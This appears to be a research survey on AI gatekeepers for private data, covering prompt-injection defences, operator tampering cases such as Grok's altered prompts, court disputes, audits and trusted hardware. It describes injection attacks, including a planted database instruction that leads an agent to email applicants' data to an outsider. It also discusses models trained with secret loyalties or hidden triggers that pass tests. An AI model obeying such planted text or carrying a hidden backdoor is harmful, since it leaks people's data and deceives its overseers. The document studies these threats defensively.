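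The remaining 0.2% understates a flaw in how protected agents work together. In a separate test with GPT-5.2, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the resulting summary to an agent that sends messages. The last agent received the summary as part of its own instructions, so it treated the planted text as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data through separate channels and reduced the attack's success rate to zero. It also lowered the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. A gatekeeper that hands work to other agents needs a similar separation.

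CaMeL checks each tool call only when it is about to happen, so a long task can fail at its last step. CaMeLoT examines the whole program before it runs and, if it finds a forbidden path, has the model repair the plan. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still have to wait until the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow.

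Tests with fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues adapted their attacks after seeing which ones worked. PIGuard, a model that screens text for injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions resisted the adapted attacks much better. Most of the ten defences tested were either insecure or caused the agent to complete far fewer of the user's tasks.

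### Use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), describes an agent that sorts bug reports on a public website. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but code then labels the agent's context as private and blocks the public comment. A developer can have the software ask a person for approval instead of refusing.

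Microsoft lists several limitations. The most serious for a gatekeeper is that data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so if a developer forgot to label the connection to a medical archive, the policies would treat patients' records as public. Microsoft was considering a stricter default. Labels also accumulate, so one untrusted bug report normally makes the rest of the session untrusted. GitHub's command-line assistant has a similar experimental feature, which covers only selected tools.

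Approval requests protect data only if people read them. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The paper's system, also from Microsoft, applies information flow control to the command line, where one short command can read many files and contact many servers. FLOWSH records what each command reads, blocks forbidden network requests, and holds back file changes until it has checked them.

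Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that required approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 points fewer tasks.

They also ran 19 attack cases in which the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote after the injection, and none succeeded. This tests such a design better than trying out clever wordings, because it assumes the model has already been fooled.

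### Removing data before an agent sees it

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, reduce what an agent receives in the first place. An agent that operates a website or an app often sends a description of the whole screen to a remote server. While it is helping with an email, that description may include a login code in an unrelated notification. Minim runs on the user's own device, where a small trained model gives every element on the screen two scores from 0 to 10: its sensitivity $s$ and how necessary it is for the task, $n$. Code then applies a fixed rule:

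$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}\text{remove} & \text{if } n<1,\\ \text{mask} & \text{if } n\ge 1 \text{ and } s\ge 5,\\ \text{keep} & \text{if } n\ge 1 \text{ and } s<5.\end{cases}$$

Masking replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder but leaves the button or field in place, so the agent can still use it.

The test of Minim covered 662 combinations of a screen and a task, drawn from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages with invented secrets added. Minim reduced leakage to 10.1% of the unfiltered level, counting only sensitive data that the task didn't need. It kept 94.9% of the elements that mattered for the task and 99.3% of the necessary buttons and fields. General-purpose models given the same scoring instructions kept slightly more of the important elements but leaked 19% to 31%.

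Nearly all of the measured improvement came from removing elements. Without masking, leakage would have been 10.14%, because the measure excludes secrets that the task needs. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well masking protects those secrets.

Minim enforces its release rule in code, but a model supplies the scores, so a wrong score can still release a secret. Yu and colleagues leave prompt injection outside their threat model and don't account for what a server could infer from a long series of screens. Minim is still useful in front of a stricter system, since the remote agent can't leak data it never received. Like AirGapAgent's minimiser, Minim must be given the task beforehand.

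### Who writes the policy

The main objection to all these designs is that somebody still has to decide what the code should enforce. To add a new service to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from input to output, and write or choose a policy. Existing lists of readers save some of this work but can be wrong. Costa and colleagues note that an email may have been shared with people who are not on its recipient list.

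A harder problem is that a summary's label depends on its sources, while whether it is safe to share depends on its content. If the Dropbox customer's employment file contains a letter about the hospital stay, a single label on the file is as coarse as a cell in the access matrix. Code will either block every summary of the file, even one that contains only dates, or allow every summary, including one that mentions the illness. Separate labels for dates and job titles would help if the file stored them as separate fields, but not if a letter mentions the dates and the illness in one sentence.

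Labels also carry little information about purpose, which matters in contextual integrity. Code can check that a referral is on file before it releases a patient's record to a specialist, but not whether a scientist who promises to delete the data will do so.

Making an exception to a label requires judgement. If a model decides, the document it reads may contain an instruction addressed to it, so its approval should permit only a narrow action, such as one reply to one named requester. Costa and colleagues suggest that software could raise a document's integrity label after a model has checked it for prompt injections, but warn that relying on such checks could weaken the security guarantee. If a person decides, the system must ask rarely enough that they keep reading the requests.

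CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted, but a gatekeeper's requester may be a stranger who lies. The data owner would therefore have to give the trusted instructions in advance, and the requester's message would count as untrusted data. A quarantined model could sort each message into one of a few types, such as "photographs" or "work history", and code could run the owner's fixed plan for that type. A liar could then influence which plan runs but could not write a new one. The AgentDojo tests don't measure how well this would work. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained, which is a reason for caution.

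The table applies these designs to several requests, assuming that the permissions and labels are correct.

| Request | What code can settle | What a model or person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks for a medical file that the owner has opened to that doctor | the whole request | nothing |
| An employer asks for job dates stored in fields the owner has approved | the whole request | nothing |
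| Marco asks for sales figures he may not see | refusal by default | whether to make an exception |
| A colleague wants a summary of a file they may read | who receives it | whether the summary is accurate |
| An employer wants a letter without its private details | who receives it and how often | which sentences to remove |
| A scientist offers money for data about an illness | refusal until the owner agrees | whether to trust the scientist |

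Correct labels also require an honest operator. Costa et al. and Kim et al. assume that nobody has tampered with the agent's configuration. An operator who changes a reader list or a policy can release the data without fooling any model.

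## Control by the operator: documented cases and institutional checks

The best-documented examples of an operator's power over a model come from a chatbot, a copyright lawsuit and a military contract. None involved a gatekeeper for private data. They are evidence of what operators can do and what pressures they face, but they don't show how often a gatekeeper's operator would abuse its position.

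### What the operator can change

Suppose again that the prospective employer asks for the Dropbox customer's work history. The operator can interfere at six points, although the employer has done nothing unusual.

| What the operator changes | Possible effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the model tells paying employers more | anyone who can read the live instructions |
| Model | a substitute model is freer with health data | someone who compares the two models' answers |
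| Data supplied | a good reference never reaches the model | someone with a copy of the archive |
| Requests | the employer's message never arrives, or staff send invented requests | the employer, in the first case only |
| Logs | the release vanishes from the customer's record | the employer, who has the answer |
| Final output | other software adds or deletes a line after the model has finished | someone with both the model's draft and the answer |

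The signs of interference are spread among people who rarely share what they know. A customer could expose a false log by asking the employer for a copy of the answer, but would first need a reason to ask. If the operator holds the archive unencrypted, its staff can also bypass the gatekeeper and copy the files directly.

### Grok's instructions

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other topics. xAI, the company that runs the chatbot, said someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to the statement quoted by Gizmodo, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

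xAI already reviewed prompt changes, but it told the public that someone had circumvented the process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

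This was the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident (The Decoder, 2025). The February change added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A similar instruction could make a gatekeeper overlook every document that embarrassed one person.

This account comes entirely from xAI, and outsiders can't check whether the changes were really unauthorised. Either one employee was able to alter what Grok told everybody, despite a review process and a recent warning, or the company itself ordered the changes and then denied it. A gatekeeper's customers would be equally exposed in both cases.

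Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok's replies were public and unrelated to the questions asked. A gatekeeper's replies are private, and an instruction to be slightly more generous to certain employers would produce answers that looked normal to everyone who saw them.

After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub. This lets outsiders criticise the instructions, and a company would probably hesitate to publish a line that favoured its owner. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, unless something like remote attestation can prove it.

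### User chats in the *New York Times* case

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

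The users were not parties to the case, and the court turned down one who asked to join it. Although no language model decided to release anything, the orders matter for gatekeepers because they show that a court order can stop even a willing operator from deleting data as promised. Gooen counted easy memory erasure among the advantages of a model over a human lawyer, but that advantage depends on the operator being free to erase. Data that the operator never held, or held only in a form it couldn't read, would have been safer.

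In July 2026, the *Times* and other news organisations asked the judge to punish OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work. OpenAI had argued that such searches would be technically burdensome and would endanger users' privacy.

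Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, gives more of the publishers' account. They first asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million. When OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, it had blacked out so much that the court reportedly called the sample unusable. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations. In April 2026, an OpenAI engineer testified under a court order. According to the publishers, this testimony revealed that the company had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit began, to estimate how far it was infringing others' rights.

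These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial. If the accusations are true, OpenAI used two of the powers in the table, those over the logs and over the data supplied. Whether or not they are true, the dispute shows how hard it is to establish what an operator holds. Large publishers with lawyers needed two years, a court order and sworn testimony to get this far, and a customer who suspects that a gatekeeper's log is incomplete has no comparable means of checking.

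In any audit of a gatekeeper, as with these redactions, removing personal details protects users but can make the record useless for checking the operator. An operator with something to hide can also cite privacy as a reason to disclose less.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 two US courts considered how much control Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has over a model it has supplied to others. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted the terms to allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the department's supply chain under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions.

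The department feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department or its contractors have deployed it, and cannot see the prompts. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. The ban on mass surveillance was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The judge ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

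On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it has no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape the model, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

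The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they apply different laws. The law in the California case covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the appeals case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the appeals majority held that a good motive is no defence. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions under the narrower definition. Neither court found that Anthropic had secretly altered a model. One well-known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the California judge saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

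Control over a model used as a gatekeeper can be divided. Anthropic kept only one of the six powers in the table, the choice of model, and could use it only when the customer accepted a new version. The department and its contractors held the other five. On the commercial service, Anthropic also runs safeguards that monitor conversations and can intervene in some of them. A data owner could therefore remove most of the developer's power by running a fixed copy on another party's machines. The owner would then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and risking that the next one behaves differently.

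Testing each new version reduces this risk, but a developer who planned a hidden change would design it to pass the tests. The California judge rightly observed that nothing in the government's record explained why such tests would miss hidden biases, but that doesn't establish that the tests would find them.

The case is also an example of a government pressuring a supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The Act can compel companies to provide goods and services. Anthropic refused and lost the business. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the appeals case, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice.

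The government held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military decisions. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. But if a gatekeeper held records about citizens, a limit on surveillance might be the only term in the contract that protected them. The supplier would have lost the contract by insisting on that term, and the next supplier might not insist on it.

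Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the matter was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind.

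### Two arguments about concentrated power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise a more general version of the department's worry about hidden behaviour. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they argue that someone who controls how an AI system is trained could give it a secret loyalty. The system would behave normally and pass its tests, but it would serve that person when it mattered. They do not report a case of this happening.

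Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems do the work of those people, a small group may need far less help. Developers also use current models to build and check the next ones, so a disloyal model could make its successors disloyal in the same way. Tampering with one model might then be enough to affect systems across a government.

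A gatekeeper could have a back door for favoured requesters, a much milder version of the same fault. Ball and colleagues' theorems already suggested that test questions might not reveal such a back door.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models with hidden triggers and found that standard safety training didn't remove them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the goal, while the team that could only talk to it did not. One model and four teams are a small sample, but the result supports Davidson and colleagues' call for auditors to have deep access to models.

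The weakest step in the argument is probably the assumption that secrecy can be kept inside the company. Training a large model leaves traces in data, code and computing records that many employees can see. Davidson and colleagues accept this obstacle and want companies to strengthen it so that nobody can alter a training run alone. The Grok incidents suggest that at least one company had weak controls of this kind over prompts in 2025, but they are poor evidence about training because a prompt is much easier to change than a trained model.

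By contrast, Gooen predicted that rulers would choose where gatekeepers apply. An authoritarian leader could impose them where they strengthen the regime, ban them where they might expose wrongdoing, and refuse one for the leader's own affairs. Gooen expected democracies to do better because power is divided. A corrupt senator damages the whole party, for example, so colleagues have a reason to insist on monitoring. Gooen also assumed that gatekeepers would on balance make whistleblowing harder, since companies could use them to watch their staff.

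These are also predictions, and Gooen offered no cases to support them. The claim about democracies is more doubtful. Politicians have reason to monitor their rivals, but those who write the rules also have an interest in exempting themselves, and members of both parties may share that interest. The prediction about authoritarian governments needs fewer assumptions, because a leader who answers to nobody can decline to be monitored.

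### Guidance that relies on the operator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that plans high-risk processing to first assess its effect on people, but the operator usually carries out that assessment itself. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), written for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data-protection regulators, explains how developers and users of language models can identify risks, rate their likelihood and severity, choose countermeasures and monitor the risks that remain. One worked example is an assistant that manages travel and appointments. The report is a contractor's advice and doesn't necessarily represent the board's official position. It supplements the legal assessment but doesn't replace it.

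The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, is preparing guidelines on language models under its own data-protection treaty. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn against treating a completed risk assessment as permission to go ahead. If an assessment shows that no countermeasure is sufficient, the operator should not start the processing, or should stop or redesign it. The draft also acknowledges that people often can't exercise their rights because they have no record they can access of what a system did with their data, and that it can be hard to identify who is accountable when several companies contribute to one system.

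Both documents help an operator that wants to do the right thing, but a captured operator would fill in the same forms. The real check is the regulator's power to investigate, which the regulator needs some reason to use.

European law gives data subjects one way to supply that reason. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a person can generally demand to know exactly who has received their data. Someone mentioned in the Dropbox customer's letters could therefore ask who had learned about them. The operator would answer from its log, so any gaps or errors in the log would carry over into the answer.

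### Audits, outside logs and shared approval

An outside auditor can find what an operator would prefer to hide if the auditor chooses which records to examine. Suppose an operator favours certain requesters in one request out of 1,000. An auditor who reads 500 randomly chosen records has a 39% chance of seeing at least one of these cases, and needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance. If the operator picks the records, the chance can be zero however many the auditor reads. The Imperial College audit of Anthropic Insights was hardly a check on the operator, because Anthropic had drawn the samples. Even an auditor who reads one of the favoured cases may not recognise it, because a release that is slightly too generous looks like an ordinary error of judgement.

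Auditors also need the right to publish their findings. If the operator can suppress them, only the operator learns what the audit found, which it could already have known. The contracts in the Insights pilot protected most of the auditors' right to publish, but Anthropic negotiated those terms itself and can offer different ones next time.

A log held by another party makes it harder for the operator to change the record of past releases. The operator can keep the data private by sending that party only a fingerprint of each release's log entry, which is a short code computed from the entry. Any later change to the entry would produce a different fingerprint and expose the alteration. Fingerprints don't reveal releases that the operator never recorded. To catch those, the requester's software could refuse any answer that came without a receipt from the outside log.

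Public logs already provide a check on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack proof of entry in these logs. In September 2015, Google used the logs to discover that a Symantec subsidiary had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The check worked because Google knew which certificates it had ordered and browser makers could punish Symantec. A gatekeeper's customer would know less about which data releases were proper, and would need some party with similar power over the operator.

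Requiring several parties to approve a change can stop a harmful one before it takes effect. After May 2025, xAI promised a simple version, in which a second employee must review a new prompt. The protection depends on how independent the reviewers are. If three parties must agree, and each independently approves 10% of harmful changes, all three will approve about one in 1,000. This calculation no longer applies if they all answer to the same chief executive, who may order them to approve. The requirement also blocks some good changes. If each party independently refuses one sound change in ten, about 27% of sound changes will fail, including urgent repairs to a gatekeeper that is leaking data.

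### Access that the operator doesn't decide

Some institutions take the decision to release data away from the organisation that holds it. Those described below have faced the same problem of letting strangers use sensitive records, although none was designed for language models.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision. The applicant must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, study risks to society that the law recognises, and publish the results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security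 or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to grant them.

This is a strong design on paper, because a platform that dislikes a study can't simply refuse it. But its record is short, since the procedure for non-public data opened only in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 gives researchers access to data that is already public, and platforms resisted even that. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

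Even when a regulator approves a data request, the platform extracts the data and so still controls what it supplies. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers under an earlier voluntary programme left out about half of its American users, and called the omission an error. An Italian researcher discovered the gap by comparing the data with a different report that the company had published. A regulator can't detect such a gap unless it has something to compare the data with.

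Genetic research has a longer history of access committees. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps genetic and health data from many studies in a database called dbGaP. A committee of NIH staff checks whether each proposed project fits what the participants consented to, such as use only in cancer research. At the European Genome-phenome Archive, the institution that contributed the data usually appoints the committee, and the archive only stores and delivers the files. That is closer to the separation a gatekeeper needs, because the party that runs the machines doesn't choose who gets access. dbGaP publishes descriptions of approved projects, but outsiders learn much less about refusals, so wrongful ones are hard to detect.

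After approving a request, the committee depends largely on the researcher's promise to follow the rules. In 2009 the journal *PNAS* retracted a paper that had used dbGaP data before its authors were allowed to publish. The breach was discovered because the paper was public, but someone who quietly passed the data on might never have been caught. Committees can also misjudge what is harmless. In 2008, researchers showed that anyone who had a person's DNA profile could use the published averages from a genetic study to tell whether that person had taken part. The NIH had been offering such averages to everyone, and began requiring committee approval for access to them.

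Software can take over part of a committee's work. In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili, Lawson and colleagues (2021) translated consent restrictions and research proposals into standard codes and had a program compare them. The program agreed with the human committee in every case they evaluated. It used fixed rules and relied on people to translate the proposals correctly. It also accepted applicants' descriptions of their projects without checking them, so it offers no protection from a requester who lies.

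A trusted research environment lets researchers analyse data without being given a copy. OpenSAFELY, developed by a team at the University of Oxford, covers the records of patients at most general practices in England. Researchers write each program using invented records. The system then runs it on the real records, inside the data centres of the companies that already store them for doctors. The researchers never see an individual record, and trained staff check the resulting tables for identifying details before release.

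NHS England decides which projects may run. Anyone can read the programs and a public log of when each one ran, so a patient group or a rival researcher can see what analyses people have run on the data. As early as 2020, the system supported a study of COVID-19 deaths that covered 17 million adults. Its safety record is hard to assess because, if the checkers missed a disclosure, probably only the person who exploited it would notice.

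Keeping the data in one place doesn't settle what people may use it for. In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model that researchers had trained in a different NHS environment on the records of about 57 million people. Doctors' organisations had complained that nobody had consulted them and that NHS England had stretched an approval for pandemic research. Their complaint didn't depend on a leak. The body that decides on access can therefore need oversight itself, which in this case came from outside organisations with enough standing to stop the work.

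| | Who decides | Who can see the decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40 | the regulator in the platform's home country | the researcher and the platform, with an overview for the public | non-public access began in late 2025; a fine over public data |
| Genetic data committees | NIH staff, or a committee chosen by the contributing institution | the applicant; dbGaP also lists approved projects | long use; known breaches of terms after release |
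| OpenSAFELY | NHS England | anyone, through public programs and logs | major studies since 2020; missed disclosures are hard to detect |

All these bodies take days or months to decide on a request. That is acceptable for a study of 17 million patients but too slow for a cousin who wants holiday photographs, since the point of using a model is to answer such requests at once. An outside body could more realistically approve the gatekeeper's instructions, model and release rules in advance, and examine a random sample of decisions afterwards. It would still need a way to check that the operator was running the approved version.

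## Hardware isolation as a check on the operator

An outside body that approves a gatekeeper's instructions and model still has to check whether the operator's machine is running them. An inspector could visit, but would only learn what was running that day. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the machine's own processor give anyone who asks evidence of what is running, as often as they ask. It also keeps the operator's staff from reading the data while the model works on it. Large companies now use TEEs for AI features on phones. However, researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs, and breaking them is easiest for an attacker who owns the machine.

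### How a processor vouches for a program

Whoever runs a server can normally read everything in its memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor reserves part of the memory and encrypts what it stores there. It blocks access by all other software, including the server's operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one server into several virtual machines. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way. Some Nvidia graphics processors have a similar mode, so a large language model can run under protection too.

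Remote attestation lets a distant user check which program is inside. Suppose the Dropbox customer's phone checks a gatekeeper before it uploads the archive:

1. As the gatekeeper's software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, called the measurement. Changing a single character of the software would change the measurement.
2. The phone sends a nonce, a random number that it has made up for this one check.
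3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce with a secret key held in its hardware.
4. The phone checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It makes sure that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value the outside body published for the approved version.
5. If everything matches, the phone sends the archive over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

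The signed report is

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\mathrm{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce}\big),$$

where $sk$ is the chip's secret key. Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from a day when the approved software was running and present it again after replacing the software.

If the measurement covers the system prompt, users could also check that a published prompt, such as Grok's, is the one in use.

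The customer still has to trust several parties. The most important is the chip maker, because any report signed with a key it has certified will pass. The customer also relies on somebody competent having read the approved software, and on the firmware that enforces the isolation having no serious flaw. Somebody also has to guard the machine itself, and in most designs that is the operator. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that the technology is not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system, and wants providers to let users attest everything the protection depends on.

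### A trusted model environment, built and tested

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a model that several parties could trust with their secrets, but did not build a complete system. Duddu and He did, and describe it in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel server and an Nvidia graphics processor, both in protected mode, and tried three uses:

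- Answering questions about a private document. A physician could ask whether a patient's symptoms fit stable angina without seeing the notes.
- Finding what several private lists have in common. Two banks could learn which kinds of suspicious payment both have flagged without showing each other the accounts.
- Searching a private database, in such a way that the server can't tell which records were relevant to the question.

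The tests used public passages and questions, with names, places, dates and contact details standing in for secrets.

Two defences try to keep these details out of the answers. The first is a form of training. A procedure disturbs the model's internal state $h$ by a small amount $\delta$, chosen to make a leak as likely as possible, and the training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it withholds the secret anyway:

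$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\text{leak}\mid h+\delta)\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\theta_0})\big].$$

The limit $r$ keeps the disturbance small. The last term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour $P_{\theta_0}$, because drift would make it less useful.

This training mainly stops the model from repeating secrets word for word. To catch paraphrases, another model, Qwen3-8B, reads every answer before release. If it finds a secret, it rewrites the answer to remove the secret.

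The table shows the results for questions about a document. Accuracy measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, with a maximum of 1. The leak columns give the share of answers that revealed a secret, directly or indirectly, when the questions were attacks.

| Model | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, both defences | Leaks, undefended | Leaks after training | Leaks, both defences |
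|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 59% | 21% | 2% |

Running an undefended model inside a TEE does not stop these leaks. The hardware keeps the operator out, but the model's output to a requester can still include anything it has read.

With both defences, leakage was 5% or less in all three uses. Accuracy fell sharply only when Gemma compared lists, from 0.78 to 0.64. Scores on unrelated general-knowledge and common-sense questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The training sometimes increased leakage. In the database task, when questions asked Gemma to describe or spell out a secret, training raised leakage from 67% to 89%, and the second model then cut it to 5%.

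These leakage figures are probably too low, for two reasons. First, standard software identified the secrets, and Duddu and He acknowledge that the tests could not detect a leak of anything it missed. It looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so it would not have marked a diagnosis as secret. Second, Qwen3-8B checked the answers and then also counted the indirect leaks, so it would tend to miss the same leaks both times. Even at a 3% leak rate, a persistent attacker would have an even chance of success after about 23 independent attempts.

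#### Signed records of each step

Ordinary attestation covers the software that was loaded. Duddu and He extend it to what the model did. The trusted execution environment (TEE) signs fingerprints of the model's weights and of each private input, then signs a record that ties the prompt, the inputs and the model to the output. It also signs records for the check and any rewriting.

In a gatekeeper, these records would let the data owner detect a substituted model, a changed instruction, a missing document or a line added to the answer. Each would produce a fingerprint that didn't match, if the owner had kept the right one for comparison. The records would not reveal requests that the operator discarded before they reached the TEE. They also wouldn't reveal that staff had invented a request, because the system would process it correctly and sign the result.

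The signatures add at most 0.18% to the running time. The protection against leaks adds much more. A model that answered a question about a document in 2 to 3 seconds took 11 to 12 seconds with the check, and about 40 if the answer needed rewriting. Processing several people's questions together reduced the time per question.

Hiding which records matter is even slower, since the model has to read the whole database for every search. It writes a short note on each record, then writes its answer from the notes. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But at about two seconds per record, searching an archive of 100,000 emails would take more than two days. Duddu and He call databases of that size prohibitive.

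They leave most side channels out of scope. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or memory use, that can reveal what a program is doing. The exception is the time a model takes to answer, which reveals roughly how long the answer is. To hide this, their system always generates the same amount of text and then discards the padding. For the other side channels, they assume that whoever sets up the TEE has added suitable protection.

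### Private processing on phones

Apple, Meta and Google use related methods for AI features that need more computing power than a phone has. These services are all meant to keep the company from reading its users' data, but none of them is used to decide what to release to strangers.

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, runs on Apple's own chips. A phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect and pays for reports of serious flaws. Because Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, users have no separate manufacturer to check the operator and depend on outsiders to notice if something in the log is wrong.

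In November 2025, Google followed with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models in protected hardware in its data centres. An outside security review found that the timing of traffic through one component could help identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once.

More is public about WhatsApp's version, which can summarise a user's messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design based on protected hardware from AMD and Nvidia, so the operator doesn't make the chips. The security firm NCC Group (2025), which spent 115 person-days reviewing the service, says it is meant to stop Meta from accessing users' data, keeping it or using it for anything else.

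A second firm, Trail of Bits, lists 28 issues in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), eight of them of high severity. Two of the medium-severity issues concerned changes of encryption keys that could reveal which user had sent a request. One of the most serious issues was that the attestation reports contained no nonce or timestamp. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who broke into one TEE once could therefore have saved its report and connection keys and used them indefinitely. This would have been much easier than breaking into every session. As far as is known, the reviewers found the flaw before it harmed anyone, but users could hardly have discovered it themselves.

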